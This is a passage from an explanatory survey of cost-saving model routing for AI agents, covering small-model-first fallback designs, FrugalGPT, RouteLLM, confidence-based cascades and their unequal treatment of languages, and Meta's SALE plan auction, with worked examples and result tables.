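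Falling prices support the view that cheap models will be able to take over more of an agent's calls, but they also weaken the case for training a specialist model.

Suppose the shop spends $1,000 a month on the email call and, instead of converting it to a specialist, keeps switching to the cheapest general model that performs as well. If the number of emails stays the same and the price falls 13-fold a year, all its future bills for this call add up to about $4,700. A specialist could never save more than that, even if it cost nothing to run. If the price falls 4.7-fold a year, the limit is about $7,800. Building a specialist could still be justified for a shop that spends a thousand times as much or needs to keep customers' emails on its own machines.

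### Estimates for three agents

Belcak and colleagues estimate how many model calls specialised small models could reliably handle in three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Work for small models | Work left for large models | Replaceable calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | Routine code, documents that follow a template | System design, planning, debugging | 60% |
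| Open Operator | Automates workflows | Simple commands, messages that follow a template | Reasoning over several steps, long conversations | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates computer programs from screenshots | Repeated sequences of clicks | Changing screens, unexpected errors | 70% |

These percentages are judgements. Belcak and colleagues describe the kinds of calls each agent makes and then give a figure, but they don't report how many calls there were or any runs using a small model. Their highest estimate is for Cradle, which has to interpret images, but they set aside models that read images and say only that most of their arguments extend to such models.

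Judging by Yang and colleagues' bug-fixing results, the 60% estimate looks optimistic for software work without fine-tuning. However, MetaGPT also writes new programs and documents, and specialised models should do better than the general models they tested.

The share of calls sent to small models can also be a poor estimate of the saving. If small models cost a twentieth as much as large ones and take 60% of calls, the bill falls by 57% when all calls are the same size. If those calls are short and make up only 30% of the original bill, it falls by 28.5%. In the SymPy fix, a few hard calls made up most of the bill after routing.

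### Small by default, large as a fallback

Belcak and colleagues don't specify what should make an agent call the large model. Sharma and Mehta do, in a design they call "SLM-default, LLM-fallback" (SLM and LLM stand for small and large language model). A router first picks a small model listed as suitable for the task. The model then writes its output under constrained decoding, and the system returns the output if it meets two conditions:

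- A validator accepts it. The validator checks the output against a schema, a formal description of the required fields and their types, and checks the arguments for the tool.
- The model's uncertainty is below a set threshold. The system can estimate this from the probabilities the model gave its words, or from how well several of its answers agree.

If either condition fails, a small verifier model tries to repair the output. The system checks the repaired version against the schema and a second uncertainty threshold. If the repaired version also fails, the system tries again, up to a set number of times. If every attempt fails, it gives the original request to the large model.

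Two details of the published procedure need changing before anyone uses it. First, it runs the small model at temperature 0, which makes the model always choose its most likely token, and it sends the same request on every attempt, so a retry will usually produce the same output. Adding the validator's error message to the next request would give the model new information. Second, the procedure returns the large model's answer without validating it, although the large model can also get an order number wrong.

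Sharma and Mehta expect the design to work best for tasks such as data extraction, where they say a model of 3 to 9 billion parameters can produce valid output more than 99% of the time. They would still use large models for complex repairs across a big codebase, for combining information from many sources and for safety-critical judgements in unfamiliar situations.

### Errors that pass a format check

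In the shop example, suppose a customer writes that one of the two lamps in order 48213 arrived broken, asks for another and says that a refund won't help. The correct record is order 48213, replacement, one item. The small model could get this record wrong in several ways.

| Record | Format check | What else could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| 48213, replacement, "a lamp" | Rejects it, because the last field must be a number | Not needed |
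| 48231, replacement, 1 | Accepts it | Looking up whether this customer placed order 48231 |
| 48213, replacement, 20 | Accepts it | Comparing the number with the order |
| 48213, replacement, 2 | Accepts it | Rereading the email |
| 48213, refund, 1 | Accepts it | Rereading the email |

Constrained decoding prevents the first error because the software restricts that field to numbers. It doesn't prevent the other four. A model that misreads the email still has to choose one of the four permitted request types, so its answer will be correctly formatted even if it is wrong. Constrained decoding also removes a possible warning sign, since a garbled record could indicate that the model was having difficulty. A system that escalates only on format errors will therefore almost never call the large model.

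The cost per success doesn't reveal the problem either, because Sharma and Mehta count a call as successful if its output fits the schema and the tool runs without an error. If the small model misreads 50 of 1,000 emails but writes 1,000 valid records, and the shop's software accepts them all, all 1,000 calls count as successes.

The uncertainty threshold can catch a misreading only when the model is unsure. Dekoninck and colleagues' cascades gained little when they had to rely on estimates from the models' own probabilities. Checks against the shop's database are more dependable where they apply. They can catch a wrong order number or an impossible quantity, but they can't show what the customer wanted.

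Sharma and Mehta acknowledge that relying heavily on validators can hide reasoning errors. They recommend tracking how often a call fits the schema but breaks a policy, such as a limit on refunds, and alerting staff when the rate jumps. For payments and other sensitive actions, they suggest having a second model review the proposed call or asking a person to approve it. Each review would cost the shop money, so it might require one for refunds but not for replacing a cheap lamp.

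## FrugalGPT and RouteLLM: choosing a model for a single question

FrugalGPT (2023) and RouteLLM (2024) estimate whether a cheap model is good enough for a single question, rather than checking only the format of its answer. FrugalGPT has a cheap model answer first and then scores the answer. RouteLLM chooses a model based only on the question. Most later policies for agents build on these methods.

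### FrugalGPT scores each answer

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built cascades from 12 commercial models whose prices differed by up to a hundredfold. Each question goes to the first model on a list. A scorer then uses the question and answer to rate the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score is above that model's threshold, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise the question goes to the next model, and the last model's answer is final.

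The scorer is DistilBERT, a text model much smaller than any of the 12. Chen and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers, labelling each model's answer as right or wrong. They used the same kind of examples to choose the order of the models and the thresholds. For a budget of *b* per question, the search looks for the list and thresholds that

maximise the average quality of the returned answers, subject to average cost ≤ *b*

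The spending limit applies to the average cost per question, so a cascade can spend a lot on a few questions if it saves on the rest. There are too many possible lists of models to try them all, so Chen and colleagues skip those in which one model rarely disagrees with the next, because a second model that gives the same answers can't correct the first.

FrugalGPT's main example is HEADLINES, a set of 10,000 financial news headlines. The task is to determine whether a headline reports the gold price as up, down or neutral, or doesn't report it at all. With a budget of one-fifth of GPT-4's cost, the search chose three models. The cascade returns the answer from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, if that answer scores above 0.96. If not, it tries J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4. The journal version (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) reports that 34% of headlines reached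 J1-Large and 17% reached GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percentage points more accurate.

FrugalGPT could beat GPT-4 because cheap models are sometimes right where expensive ones are wrong. GPT-J classified about 6% of all the headlines correctly when GPT-4 got them wrong. With two newer models, Llama 3 70B was right and GPT-4 Turbo wrong on 5% of headlines, and they gave identical answers on 87%.

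FrugalGPT is best known for matching GPT-4's accuracy on HEADLINES at 98% lower cost. The saving was 73% on a legal task, identifying sentences that overrule an earlier case, and 59% on answering questions about a passage. The scorer makes mistakes. In one example, all three models gave the same answer, but the scorer rejected the first two, so the question incurred the cost of all three. Chen and colleagues warn that the method needs labelled examples similar to the questions it will receive.

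### RouteLLM learns from people's votes

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained a router on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. They had about 65,000 usable votes on 64 models, which left very few for any one pair. They therefore grouped the models into ten tiers by Arena score, and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. Each vote between a strong and a weak model became a training example that included the prompt and the result but not the answers, so the router has to learn which kinds of prompt give the strong model an advantage.

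The most successful of their four predictors, called matrix factorization, represents each prompt and each model as a list of numbers. It combines the two lists into a score δ for how well the model should answer the prompt. The chance that the large model wins is then

*P*(large wins) = σ(δ<sub>large</sub> − δ<sub>small</sub>)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises as the large model's lead grows. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

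The router sends a prompt to the large model if this probability is at least α, a threshold between 0 and 1. To choose α, a developer can run the predictor on a sample of past prompts. If a fifth of them score 0.7 or more, setting α to 0.7 will send about a fifth of similar traffic to the large model. Raising α saves money, as raising λ does in the general routing rule.

Ong and colleagues tested the router with a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much. They measured the share of calls that had to go to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models.

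| Benchmark | Random choice | Best router, Arena votes only | Best router, with added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

The added data for MT Bench and GSM8K was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. For MMLU, it was about 1,500 exam questions with known answers. Routers trained only on Arena votes did little better than chance on exams and worse than chance on arithmetic. Ong and colleagues attribute this to how few Arena prompts resemble those questions. But the routers also worked without retraining on MT Bench with two other pairs of models, Claude 3 Opus with Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B with 8B.

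RouteLLM's main result is a 3.7-fold cost saving at 95% of GPT-4's quality on MT Bench. That saving is relative to choosing between the models at random. Compared with sending every question to GPT-4, the bill would fall about sevenfold, but quality would fall too. The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because Mixtral alone seems to have reached about 89% of GPT-4's score. GPT-4 scored 9.3 out of 10 and the router scored 8.8, halfway between the two models, which implies a score of about 8.3 for Mixtral.

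### Hybrid LLM and AutoMix

Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, also chose from the question alone, but trained their router on automatic quality scores. They sampled ten answers per question from each model and calculated how often the small model's answer scored at least as well as the large one's. A question counts as "easy" if the small model can match the large one, even if both answer badly. When the large model was nearly always better, they let the small model's answer score lower by some margin, since otherwise almost no question would count as easy. With Llama 2 7B and 13B, the router sent 40% of questions to the smaller model with no drop in quality. Sending the same share to the smaller model lowered quality by 2.9% with Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5, and by 10.3% with the much weaker FLAN-T5 800M and Llama 2 13B. The often-quoted figure of 40% with no drop in quality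 therefore comes from two similar models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites it alongside FrugalGPT's 98% but warns that such figures aren't directly comparable, because each depends on the models, tests and settings used.

In *AutoMix*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had the small model check its own answer against a passage supplied with the question. For example, when Llama 2 13B answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, the same model rejected the answer because the passage didn't mention it. AutoMix repeats the check several times and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as its confidence. A second component learns from as few as 50 examples how far to trust that number, and it can keep a doubtful answer if the large model would probably fail too. With Mistral 7B and GPT-4, AutoMix gained between 12% and 157% more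 accuracy per unit of extra cost than mixing the models at random, depending on the dataset. FrugalGPT ranged from 17% less to 20% more in the same tests. Aggarwal and colleagues counted the cost of the check as one more call to the small model for every question. They designed the method for questions that come with a text or a dialogue, so it doesn't cover factual questions with nothing to check against.

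### One headline through both methods

One of the HEADLINES questions was "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data". FrugalGPT's cascade correctly answered that the gold price went down, but GPT-4 got it wrong.

Suppose the prompt, including eight sample headlines, takes 300 tokens and the answer takes one. At the prices Chen and colleagues list, GPT-J costs 0.007 cents, J1-Large 0.033 cents and GPT-4 0.906 cents. A router like RouteLLM could choose between GPT-J and GPT-4 for the same headline. The router would add about 0.0003 cents, which the table leaves out.

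| Outcome | Cascade pays | Router pays |
|---|---|---|
| Returns GPT-J's answer | 0.007 cents | 0.007 cents |
| Returns J1-Large's answer | 0.040 cents | not an option |
| Returns GPT-4's answer | 0.946 cents | 0.906 cents |

If GPT-J has the right answer and either method still uses GPT-4, the cost rises at least 130-fold. For this headline, GPT-4's wrong answer would also replace GPT-J's right one. If GPT-J is wrong and the method keeps its answer, the question costs only 0.007 cents with either method, and the mistake can't be detected from the bill.

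When a question reaches GPT-4, the cascade costs 4% more than the router, and the user waits for three models in turn. In return, the scorer's decision is based on a model's answer, "down", while the router has only the headline. That is a good trade when the first model is this cheap. It is a worse one for a pool like OI-MAS's, where the largest model cost five and a half times as much as the smallest, so trying the smallest first would add 18% to the cost of every question that went on to the largest.

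### Using the small model's confidence

FrugalGPT and RouteLLM both need training data. A simpler cascade passes a question to the large model whenever the small model is unsure of its answer. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* with three pairs of open models: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. They used multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities the small model gave its top two answers. Probabilities of 45% and 40%, for example, gave a confidence of 0.05.

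Both models answered every question. Hossen and colleagues then calculated what the accuracy would have been if the large model had taken only the least confident 25% or 50%, and compared this with escalating the same number of questions at random. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four languages, and its last two columns give the gain over random escalation in percentage points.

| Task | Models | Small alone | Large alone | 50% escalated | Gain at 25% | Gain at 50% |
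|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | Qwen3 | 48.7% | 74.5% | 66.3% | +3.3 | +4.7 |
| | Gemma 3 | 39.0% | 71.6% | 58.0% | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 36.9% | 63.5% | 51.6% | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | Qwen3 | 75.3% | 84.3% | 83.2% | +3.8 | +3.5 |
| | Gemma 3 | 53.6% | 86.2% | 72.2% | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 57.4% | 83.2% | 76.0% | +6.3 | +5.6 |
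| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | Qwen3 | 20.8% | 29.3% | 24.9% | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| | Gemma 3 | 15.7% | 26.0% | 19.9% | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 14.8% | 23.6% | 20.3% | +0.7 | +1.1 |

Most of the improvement over the small model comes from using the large model on half the questions. Choosing those questions by the small model's confidence adds a few points on reading and topic classification and almost nothing on knowledge and reasoning. The large models could have corrected about 15% to 18% of the answers on the knowledge and reasoning task, but the small models were often confident in wrong answers. Of the fifth of answers they were most confident in, 63% to 86% were wrong.

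The time savings also shrank quickly as the cascades escalated more questions. With 25% of questions escalated, the cascades took 28% to 58% less time than the large model alone. With 50% escalated, the saving was 32% for Gemma 3 but only 3% for Qwen3 and 1% for Llama 3.2. Llama's small model took 41% as long as its large one, so if all questions were the same length, its cascade would stop saving time at 59% escalation. It reached that point sooner because the low-confidence questions tended to be longer.

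### One threshold for four languages

Hossen and colleagues ranked the questions in all four languages together, which is equivalent to using one confidence threshold for every language. At the 50% budget, the large model received on average 44% of the English questions, 51% of the Hindi, 52% of the Urdu and 53% of the Bangla. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations of task and model family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. The widest gap was on reading comprehension with Qwen3, where 28% of English questions and 59% of Hindi questions went to the large model.

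Some of this is reasonable, because Qwen3 1.7B answered 72% of the English reading questions correctly but only 43% of the Hindi ones, so it needed less help in English. Sending unequal shares of questions to the large model is harder to defend when the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different languages. Suppose a small model makes 40 mistakes per 100 questions in each of two languages, and the large model could correct them all. In the first language, the small model's confidence falls below the threshold on 30 of its mistakes, so those questions go to the large model. In the second, it assigns higher probabilities to its wrong answers, and only 10 of them fall below the threshold. Users of both languages need the same amount of help, but users of the first get three times as many corrections.

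On the knowledge task, Qwen3's confidence was no better than chance at identifying mistakes the large model could correct. The cascade still sent 56% of Bangla questions and 45% of Urdu questions to the large model, and the higher rate for Bangla brought no benefit.

Hossen and colleagues also tried ranking each language separately and escalating the same share of each. The change in overall accuracy was statistically significant in only two of the nine combinations, both with Qwen3. The single ranking was 0.7 points better on reading comprehension, and equal shares were 0.4 points better on the knowledge task. On average, equal shares raised accuracy in English by 1.35 points and lowered it in the other three languages by 0.3 to 0.6 points. English already had the highest accuracy, so equal shares widened its lead over Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points.

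These were all small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to larger models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on language. A single threshold could also treat two departments of a company unequally if the small model is more confident in its wrong answers to one department's questions than to the other's.

### What changes when the task is an agent's

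Even for a single question, the prompt only partly shows how hard the task is, which limits how well a router can choose a model from it. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Most performed similarly, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best router in that benchmark averaged 71.9, against 68.0 for the best single model and 91.6 for a perfect choice on every question. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers, including RouteLLM and Hybrid LLM designs. As cited in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, it found that much of the remaining gap comes from failing to learn which model will answer a particular question correctly.

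An agent's prompt is an even poorer guide to the task's difficulty, since similar bug reports can need very different fixes. Choosing the wrong model also has longer-lasting effects, because an agent's mistakes affect its later steps, while a mistake on one headline doesn't affect the next.

Confidence is easiest to measure when the answer is short. Hossen and colleagues needed the probabilities of a single token, the letter of the chosen answer. For a longer text, one could multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but the product falls with length regardless of quality. If a model gives every token a probability of 99%, the product is 90% for ten tokens and under 1% for 500. *RouteLMT* (2026), which covers routing for translation, cites earlier work that found this bias and got better results from rules trained on the uncertainty of individual tokens. An agent's trajectory can run to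 thousands of tokens, many of them routine, so one badly chosen command barely changes the average token probability. A short answer also keeps a cascade's first attempt cheap. Running a small model to the end of an agent's task before checking the result adds the cost of dozens of calls, and the large model can't use the small one's prompt cache.

FrugalGPT's scorer also depends on answers that someone can label as right or wrong. A headline has one correct label out of four, but an action such as opening a file or running a search has no correct label, because it may prove useful only ten steps later or be one of several actions that would have worked. Labelling only the finished task avoids this problem but doesn't show which step needed the large model. Later systems use other evidence, such as the small model's plan in SALE, its progress reports in AgentCollab and records of past runs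 in RSI-Router. AutoMix's check has a similar problem, because the text needed to check an edit usually doesn't exist until the agent has written and run a test.

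## SALE: choosing an agent by comparing plans

In SALE (Strategy Auctions for Workload Efficiency), several agents each write a short plan for the same task, and the system picks one agent by weighing the quality of each plan against the agent's price. A plan can give a router better evidence than the task's wording, and it takes less compute to produce than a small agent's full attempt. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues developed SALE at Meta after measuring how far small agents fall behind large ones as tasks get longer, and they describe it in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026).

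### Small agents on longer tasks

For this measurement, Alazraki and colleagues built HST-Bench, a set of 354 search tasks and 399 coding tasks that records how long a person needs for each. For most tasks, the researchers averaged the stopwatch times of at least three people trained in computer science or a related field, who worked without AI help. For the hardest coding problems, they used published estimates. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of two lines of Python raises one number to the power of another, take up to 6 seconds, and the longest take up to an hour.

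The agents ran on four Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They could search the web and run Python code, and they had at most 100 steps per task.

| | Tasks of up to 6 seconds | Tasks of 12.5 to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks solved by the 32B agent | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 4B agent's success rate as a share of that | 87% | 25% |
| Coding tasks solved by the 32B agent | 95.0% | 22.8% |
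| 4B agent's success rate as a share of that | 92% | 17% |

The gap widened gradually across the three middle groups. The 25% for the longest search group is a rough figure because the group has only 32 tasks, and the 32B agent solved four of them and the 4B agent one. The coding result is more reliable, with the 32B agent solving about 18 of 79 tasks and the 4B agent about 3.

The groups differ in subject as well as length. Most of the shortest search tasks are trivia questions, while all the longest are chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A small model may fail these expert questions because it has less knowledge, regardless of how many steps they take. The time people need for a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for agents. On the computer-use tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents took more steps when people needed longer,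 but 44% of the tasks that people could finish within half an hour were hard for agents.

Alazraki and colleagues found that larger agents made up for their higher price by using fewer tokens only on simple tasks. On longer tasks, the larger agents' trajectories, the full records of their steps, were often as long as the smaller agents' or longer. Where they were shorter, the saving was too small to offset the higher price. The 32B agent cost 36 cents per million tokens, compared with 5 cents for the 4B agent.

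These results are evidence against using small models alone for long tasks. They are still consistent with the claim by NVIDIA's researchers that small models can handle most of an agent's calls, because a small difference per step can produce a wide gap over a whole task. Suppose that a single wrong step ruins a task, and that a small model gets 98% of steps right and a large one 99.5%. Over 10 steps, the small agent succeeds 82% of the time and the large one 95%, a ratio of 86%. Over 100 steps, the rates are 13% and 61%, a ratio of 22%. These ratios are close to the measured ones. A system that could identify the 2% of steps the small model gets wrong would rarely need the large model. SALE can't switch models between steps, because it picks one agent for the whole task.

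Success still rises steeply with size in a newer model family. On *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with adjustable task length and difficulty, Qwen3.5 models scored from 0.6% with 0.8 billion parameters to 74.7% with 27 billion.

### How SALE scores a plan

Many agents already write a plan before they act. SALE has all four agents write one and treats each plan as a bid. It estimates the cost *C* of using an agent as

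*C* = *w*<sub>c</sub> × *price per token* × *length of plan*

and the value *V* as

*V* = *w*<sub>h</sub> × *entropy* + Σ *w*<sub>j</sub> × *score from judge j*

SALE chooses the agent with the lowest *C* − *V*. This resembles the general routing rule, but uses features of the plan instead of the estimated cost and chance of success.

SALE uses the length of a plan to estimate how long the work will be, because longer plans tend to lead to longer trajectories and more failures. The four agents also act as judges, and each scores every plan, including its own, from 0 to 5.

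Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens while writing the plan. Confidence-based cascades call a larger model when this kind of uncertainty is high, whereas SALE rates a plan more favourably for it. Alazraki and colleagues cite research linking higher entropy to more informative, less repetitive reasoning. Entropy received the largest weight in both search and coding.

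SALE sets its weights using 68 search tasks and 88 coding tasks, choosing the values that make the worst score of any winning plan as good as possible. The formula doesn't include whether any agent solved the task, so a good score predicts success only as far as price, length, entropy and the judges' ratings do.

The first winner is provisional. Every agent cheaper than the winner can revise its plan after seeing plans that won and lost in up to eight earlier auctions for similar tasks. SALE scores the revised plans, and if the best one beats the provisional winner's plan, SALE chooses the agent that wrote it instead. The chosen agent then carries out its plan.

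In one search task, the agents had to find the first year Apple's share price went above $50, without adjusting for stock splits. The original plan was to look up the date and then check it against the history of splits. The revised plan, which won the auction, included a specific query for split dates and ratios and a separate step for comparing them with the first result. The agent answered correctly.

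A winning plan in this memory is one that won an auction, so agents learn from the examples to write plans that score well, whether or not those plans worked. Alazraki and colleagues defined winning this way because a deployed system often can't tell whether an answer was right.

### An invented auction

This example uses real prices, in dollars per million tokens, but everything else is invented. The weights are 0.05 for cost, 5 for entropy and 0.25 for each judge's score.

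| Agent | Price | Plan length | Cost | Entropy | Sum of four scores | Value | Cost minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.05 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 6 | 2.50 | −2.25 |
| 8B | 0.09 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 10 | 3.50 | −3.05 |
| 14B | 0.16 | 125 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 15 | 4.95 | **−3.95** |
| 32B | 0.36 | 150 | 2.70 | 0.24 | 18 | 5.70 | −3.00 |

The 32B agent has the best plan, but the 14B agent is the provisional winner because its plan is nearly as good and costs much less. The two cheaper agents now revise their plans.

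| Agent | Price | Plan length | Cost | Entropy | Sum of four scores | Value | Cost minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, revised | 0.05 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 10 | 3.50 | −3.10 |
| 8B, revised | 0.09 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 16 | 5.10 | **−4.20** |

The 8B agent's new plan is twice as long, but the judges score it much higher, so the 8B agent gets the task. If the 32B agent had written its plan in 75 tokens instead of 150, with the same entropy and scores, its total would have been −4.35 and it would have won. So the choice can depend on how concisely a model writes its plan, even when this doesn't affect the work that follows.

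### Results against the largest agent and other routers

Alazraki and colleagues compared SALE with the 32B agent and with four existing routing methods. WTP looks up how the agents did on similar tasks. CARROT and TO-Router use trained text models to predict which agent will do well. FrugalGPT runs agents in turn until a scorer accepts an answer. The last row of the table shows the result of always choosing the smallest agent that would succeed, which is possible only in hindsight. Prices are per million tokens.

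| Method | Search solved | Search price | Coding solved | Coding price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| WTP | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| CARROT | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TO-Router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| FrugalGPT | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| SALE without memory | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| SALE | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
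| Perfect choice | 77.9% | $0.07 | 68.4% | $0.08 |

SALE solved about 12 more search tasks and 11 more coding tasks than the 32B agent, and it cost 42% less on search and 25% less on coding. It assigned only about 35% of the search tasks and 60% of the coding tasks to the 32B agent.

The published significance tests are based on rerunning SALE with the tasks in five different orders, so they don't show whether the gains would hold on other tasks. If SALE and the 32B agent had different outcomes on 38 or more of the 354 search tasks, a gap of 12 tasks could be due to chance. But SALE was ahead in all ten groups of tasks, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if neither were better.

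SALE can beat its own largest agent because the agents fail on different tasks. For example, one task was to count the studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009. The 32B agent planned to look up when she died and exclude albums released after her death, which wasn't part of the task, and got the answer wrong. The 8B agent planned only to count the albums in the date range, and got it right. In other cases, the 32B agent answered from memory instead of searching, or wrote code without testing it.

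The auction was much worse at identifying easy tasks. The 4B agent could have solved 61% of the search tasks assigned to the 32B agent, and every coding task of up to 6 seconds assigned to the 14B or 32B agent. The auction rarely chose an agent that was too small.

The comparison with other routers is less convincing than the comparison with the 32B agent. All the methods learned from the same 68 search and 88 coding tasks, which were mostly easy. The search tasks all came from one set of short factual questions, and the coding tasks were multiple-choice questions and easy programming problems. SALE needs little data because it has only six weights to set. WTP bases each prediction on the 50 most similar training tasks, which was most of the training set, so its predictions could hardly vary from one task to the next. These results show that SALE works better than the other routers when training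 data is scarce, but not how well the others would do with thousands of varied examples.

FrugalGPT also wasted a whole trajectory each time it rejected an answer, and its cascade could run up to three trajectories. Its scorer had been trained on a few dozen simple tasks, but it had to judge answers that depended on a long series of searches or edits.

On all but the easiest coding tasks, FrugalGPT's price was $0.61, exactly the sum of the prices of the 8B, 14B and 32B agents, so all three apparently ran on nearly every task. On the longest coding tasks, FrugalGPT solved only 10.1%, compared with 22.8% for the 32B agent alone. If the 32B agent had run last, its answers would have been final and the two success rates would have matched. The cascade probably ended with a smaller agent, discarding many of the 32B agent's answers after paying for them.

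### Which parts of the auction matter

Alazraki and colleagues removed one part of SALE at a time and, when they removed a term from the formulas, reset the other weights.

| Version | Search solved | Search price | Coding solved | Coding price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SALE | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |
| Without price | 65.4% | $0.23 | 59.4% | $0.26 |
| Without plan length | 66.0% | $0.29 | 58.7% | $0.28 |
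| Without entropy | 65.5% | $0.23 | 59.1% | $0.26 |
| Without any judges' scores | 63.7% | $0.23 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Other agents' scores only | 64.1% | $0.21 | 58.8% | $0.26 |
| Each agent's own score only | 63.2% | $0.07 | 48.7% | $0.07 |

Every part of SALE helped, but most changes lowered the success rate by only one to three points. Replacing the four judges with any one of them lowered it by 0.6 to 2.3 points, and the largest judge wasn't reliably the best. Memory added about one point. On a sample of 100 tasks, a memory of 25 past auctions cut the share of work going to the 32B agent from 35% to 17%, and a larger memory made almost no further difference.

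The last row of the table shows a version in which only an agent's opinion of its own plan counted. The small agents rated their own plans highly and won most of the work. This turned out badly for coding, but for search this version nearly matched the 32B agent's success rate at a fifth of the price. The full auction's success rate on search was four points higher, but it cost three times as much per token, so the simpler version could be the better choice for a user on a tight budget whose searches are short. The simpler version solved only 5.6% of the longest search tasks, less than half as many as the 32B agent.

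### Why the agents don't name their own price

In an ordinary auction, bidders set their own prices. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) point out in *MarketBench* that SALE isn't literally a market, because its agents don't estimate their own costs and chances of success. Their experiments suggest that avoiding such estimates is an advantage for now. They asked six models to forecast their chances of success and token use on 93 software bugs. The models each solved between 75% and 81% of the bugs, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61% to 93%. Their forecasts of token use were far worse, and half of these were no more than 2% of the true figure. Telling the models about their past results improved the forecasts but barely improved the outcome of a simulated auction.

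Later systems correct the forecasts or replace them. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) adjusts each model's stated confidence using its past accuracy, subtracts a penalty for cost and gives each part of a task to the highest bidder. It scored 71.9% on 2,000 exam questions, compared with 68.1% for the better of its two models, but some of the gain may come from splitting the questions into steps. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to bid on behalf of each agent. An agent buys the unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent, so it profits only if its work raises the price.

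SALE avoids forecasts, but the evidence it uses instead is also fairly weak. The judges' scores correlated well with those of human experts (0.74 to 0.82), but their correlation with whether the agent went on to solve the task was only 0.36. Plan length also had a correlation of 0.36 with trajectory length. In both cases, one quantity accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

### Price per token and cost per task

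The prices reported for SALE are averages of the chosen agents' token prices, as FrugalGPT's $0.61 shows. That figure makes sense only as the sum of its three agents' prices (9, 16 and 36 cents per million tokens), with every trajectory counted as equally long. The true average price per million tokens must lie between 9 and 36 cents.

SALE would save nothing on search if its trajectories were on average 71% longer than the 32B agent's, and nothing on coding if they were 33% longer. The measured trajectory lengths suggest that the difference is smaller than this on long tasks, but Alazraki and colleagues don't report SALE's total spending per task. They also leave out the cost of tools, including the separate search agent that answers web queries.

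The auction adds few tokens to a task. The agents write about 670 extra tokens per search task and 1,040 per coding task, while a trajectory runs to tens of thousands or even millions. These counts appear to exclude input tokens. Each judge also reads the task and every plan, and an agent revising its plan reads up to eight old tasks with two plans each. The total is still small relative to a long task, but it may be significant for a question that a person could answer in 6 seconds.

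Token prices are a worse guide when the models come from different developers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in total in 21.8% of pairings. The figure is 32% in the revised version, which covers 12 tasks and includes agents. Small models can also show this reversal. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a router for agents that call tools, Qwen3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5 nano but cost 29% more per query, partly because it broke the same text into twice as many tokens.

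Token counts alone are no better at predicting cost. On the long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million tokens per attempt and cost $234.63, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million and cost $105.08. A version of SALE for such models would need each agent's measured cost on past tasks. Plan length would capture some of the difference, because a model that splits text into more tokens also writes plans with more tokens.

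### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest agent in these experiments is far below the frontier. It failed seven in eight of the longest search tasks and cost only about seven times as much as the smallest agent. The auction tends to give easy tasks to large agents, which would be much more expensive if the price gap were eighty-fold, as it is between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The small agents would also have to judge plans written by a far more capable model, and nobody has tested whether they can.

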